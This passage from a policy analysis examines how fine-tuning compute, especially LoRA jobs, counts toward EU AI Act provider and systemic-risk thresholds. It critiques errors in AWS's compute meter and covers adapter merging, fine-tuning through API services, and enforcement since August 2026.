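| AWS's 30% of its minimum estimate | 4.5 × 10^23 | 1.6 trillion |
| One third of the estimate from 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.5 trillion |

AWS's own threshold is nearly five times too low, and the default is 63 times too low. Both errors are much larger than the difference between 6ND and the 4+2 formula.

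AWS advises developers to use the default threshold unless the model's provider has documented the pre-training compute. The European Commission allows the default only if the modifier also cannot estimate that compute. AWS's walkthrough doesn't attempt an estimate for Llama-3.2-3B because Meta hasn't published an exact number. The default equals a third of that model's compute only if Meta trained it on about 5.2 trillion tokens. It is too strict if Meta used more tokens and too lenient if Meta used fewer.

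The meter also applies the default when a developer knows that the base took less than 10^23 FLOP. For a base of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, the default is two thirds of the original compute. The one-third rule may not apply to a base this small, because it falls below the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. But the Commission accepts that such a model can exceptionally be general-purpose, and one third of its compute would then be 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

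For systemic-risk models, AWS's table, decision flow and code are inconsistent. The next table shows the result of applying each to a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Source of the rule | Threshold if the modifier knows the base's compute | Threshold if the modifier knows only that it is a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
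| AWS's table | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| AWS's decision flow | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| AWS's code | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

AWS's table matches the guidelines except for its 30% figure. The decision flow applies a fixed threshold even when the modifier knows the base model's training compute. The code has no rule for systemic-risk models, so someone modifying one who leaves the base model's compute blank gets a threshold 100 times too low.

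Nearly all these errors would make the meter flag a job too early. A false alarm is least burdensome when the company releases its modified model under a free and open-source licence and the base model carries no systemic risk. The company would then think it needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, but not the technical documentation. A false alarm is most burdensome when the base model carries systemic risk, because the company would wrongly conclude that it has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the modified model's risks.

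AWS suggests switching to LoRA as one way to get back below the threshold. By AWS's formula, this works only if full fine-tuning would use less than 1.5 times the threshold. If full fine-tuning would use twice the threshold, LoRA on the same tokens would still use 1.33 times the threshold.

### Cumulative thresholds

For thresholds that apply to a model's total compute, the formula for LoRA matters only if the base is already close to the line. Suppose the original provider of a dense model with 400 billion parameters has used 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and then runs a LoRA job on 100 billion tokens:

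- **6ND:** 9.8 × 10^24 + 2.4 × 10^23 = 1.004 × 10^25 FLOP.
- **4+2 formula:** 9.8 × 10^24 + 1.6 × 10^23 = 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the second is below it. But both round to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures, the precision the European Commission asks for in notifications. If the provider had used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP before the LoRA job, both totals would have been below the threshold.

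The choice of formula changes the classification only within a narrow range of base-model compute. If 6ND puts a LoRA job at 1% of the base model's compute, that range is 9.90 to 9.93 × 10^24 FLOP. For California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, both ends of the range are ten times higher. A small error in the estimate of the original training compute would matter more than the choice of formula.

The Commission expects the original provider to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training begins and to keep monitoring it throughout the model's life. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. A fine-tuning job planned long after release can therefore require notification before it starts.

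A downstream modifier could reach both thresholds at once. Suppose it trains adapters on a base model trained with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 6ND gives 3.0 × 10^24 for the job. That is 35% of the base model's compute, so the company becomes a provider. The new model's cumulative compute appears to include the base model's, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25, which would create a presumption of systemic risk. The 4+2 formula gives 2.0 × 10^24 for the same job, or 24% of the base, so the company doesn't become a provider.

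*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended that the United States add fine-tuning compute to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This rule would widen the range of base models for which the two formulas disagree. Suppose a LoRA job uses 16% of the base model's training compute by 6ND and 10.7% by the 4+2 formula. If fine-tuning always counted, the formulas would disagree for base models trained with between 8.6 and 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the 15% rule, they would disagree from 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP up to the threshold of 10^26, because the whole job would count under 6ND and none of it under the 4+2 formula.

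### Repeated and merged adapters

There is no settled rule on whether to add together the compute from successive rounds of training. If they are added, the choice of formula can change the classification with LoRA. Three rounds of adapter training, each using 15% of the base model's compute as calculated by 6ND, total 45%, which is above the one-third threshold. By the 4+2 formula, the same rounds total 30%, which is below it.

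A company might train separate adapters for ten customers, each with 5% of the base model's training compute. If each customer's model uses one adapter, each model has been modified with only 5% of that compute, although the company has used 50% in total. Adding the adapters' compute together would count ten small modifications as one large modification that no model contains.

Merging the ten adapters into one model changes the classification. The Commission includes the training of all merged weights in cumulative compute. It doesn't say whether the same applies to the one-third rule, but each adapter's training produced part of the change to the released weights, so adding all ten is the better reading. That puts the merged model above the one-third threshold, at 50%. Merging itself takes almost no compute, so measuring only that step would miss nearly all of the total.

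A developer may also train many adapters to find good settings and keep only the best. If each of twenty trial runs takes 2% of the compute used to train the base model, together they take 40%, but only one run contributes to the released weights. The Commission excludes work that helps only through what people learn from it, which covers most of these trials. It does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, even if the data is discarded. A developer that uses the rejected models' outputs as private training data would therefore have to count the compute used to generate those outputs if the cumulative definition applies.

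The gap is larger when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose one company modifies a base model using 30% of the base's training compute and releases the result, and a second company uses the same amount of compute to train that release further. Neither exceeds one third, so neither becomes a provider under the indicative test, although the final model has had 60% more training compute than the base. It is also unclear whether the second company should compare its compute with that of the original base model, which gives 30%, or with that of the version it downloaded, which gives 23%.

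AWS's meter writes a separate report for each job and compares that job alone with the threshold. It can store the reports in a database so that a company can add them up, but the company has to decide which jobs belong to the same released model.

### Fine-tuning through an online service

Many developers fine-tune models through an application programming interface (API). The customer uploads data, and the service trains the model on its own servers and usually keeps the weights. Because the European Commission emphasizes control of the model's weights, the service is probably the modifier.

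Under another part of the guidelines, the Commission treats a company as the provider if it has another company develop a model for it and places that model on the market. A customer who orders a fine-tuned model and sells it under its own name is in a similar position, which suggests that the customer is the provider even though the service runs the training. The Commission leaves the answer to a case-by-case assessment.

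The threshold that applies depends on whether the customer or the service counts as the modifier. If the customer does, the one-third rule applies to the customer's job. If the service does, and it is also the original provider, the one-third rule doesn't apply, and the compute could count towards the base model's total. Ten thousand jobs of 10^21 FLOP each would add 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the systemic-risk threshold without any change to the shared base. That result is hard to defend, because each customer's model contains only one of the adapters.

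A customer who counts as the modifier may not know the model's size or whether the service uses LoRA. The customer can still use the ratio at the start of this section, because it depends mainly on token counts. If the texts are of similar length and the customer uses less than a third of the original tokens, the job is below the threshold with either training method. If the original token count is also unknown, the customer needs the replacement threshold, which requires a figure in FLOP.

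In practice, a high estimate of the compute is usually enough to settle the classification. Even if the service trains all the parameters of a model with one trillion active parameters, the job would need about 5.6 billion tokens of short texts to reach the threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The replacement threshold for a systemic-risk model would allow 100 times as many tokens. A customer who uploads ten million tokens is far below both thresholds.

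### Compute as a measure of change

The one-third rule is meant to identify modifications that change a model significantly, but critics object that compute is a poor measure of such changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds for original training by arguing that training compute corresponds to performance, with occasional surprising jumps. That relationship is weaker for fine-tuning, where the choice of data can matter more than the amount.

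Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their base models: Bloomz and Flan, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in every case, but Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that it can greatly change a model's capabilities, particularly on narrow tasks. They also report a statistically significant gain of about 2% once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute. Both 10% and 14.4% are well below the EU's threshold of one third.

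They also cite studies of what happens inside models, which suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms and rarely changes the underlying capabilities. A large jump in a test score may therefore mean that a model has become better at using something it had already learned. This weakens the objection for general capabilities but not for risk, because an ability the model rarely used can become dangerous once the model uses it reliably.

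Even if LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model equally, the 4+2 formula counts one-third less compute for LoRA. A LoRA job at 30% of the base model's compute would fall below the threshold, while full fine-tuning on the same tokens, at 45%, would exceed it.

The evidence on whether LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model equally is mixed. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning until the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity, and *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found it nearly as effective. However, *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* found that LoRA performed much worse for one model family. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the base model's existing abilities.

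For ordinary jobs, LoRA can therefore change a model nearly as much as full fine-tuning, but these jobs use far less than one third of the original training compute. A job near that threshold would have a third to a half as many tokens as the original training, and a low-rank adapter would probably run out of capacity long before the end. Each further token would then add compute but change the model less and less. This gives some support to a lower count for LoRA, although none of these studies shows that the right discount is a third.

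The European Commission set its threshold in compute, and its general formula counts operations performed. These are reasons not to apply 6ND to both methods, even though doing so would treat equal amounts of data equally and the Commission partly justifies the rule by the data that a large modification uses. If the Commission wants LoRA and full fine-tuning to have the same limit, it could set that limit in tokens.

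The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says the one-third criterion is only an indication of whether a model has changed significantly. It adds that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking", and that its approach may change. Its summary page, European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, says that significant modifications, but not minor changes, bring provider duties.

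This reply works better for modifications above the threshold than for those below it. A company slightly above one third can argue that its model has hardly changed. If the base model carries systemic risk, the company can submit such arguments with its notification, supported by benchmark results. However, it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. A company at 2% has no comparable reason to test its model, even if the modification has made the model much more dangerous.

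### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists powers to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict access to a model, and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

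The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security and external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

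Neither article mentions a dispute over a FLOP count or a request to a downstream modifier. But Mätzler, who represents providers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models. A company that fine-tunes models would need a documented compute estimate to make the same check.

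A wrong count could also expose a provider to a fine without changing a classification. According to Mondaq, requests to model providers must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that copies an automatic report into its reply would be responsible for its figures, including any incorrect parameter or token count.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the number of safety incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' responses.

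Regulators still depend heavily on what companies report. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano* argues that current AI laws provide no way to verify claims about training compute. This is too strong for the EU, where the Commission can now demand documents and evaluate models, although the documents may only repeat the provider's own count. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the signatories ask EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about compute use.
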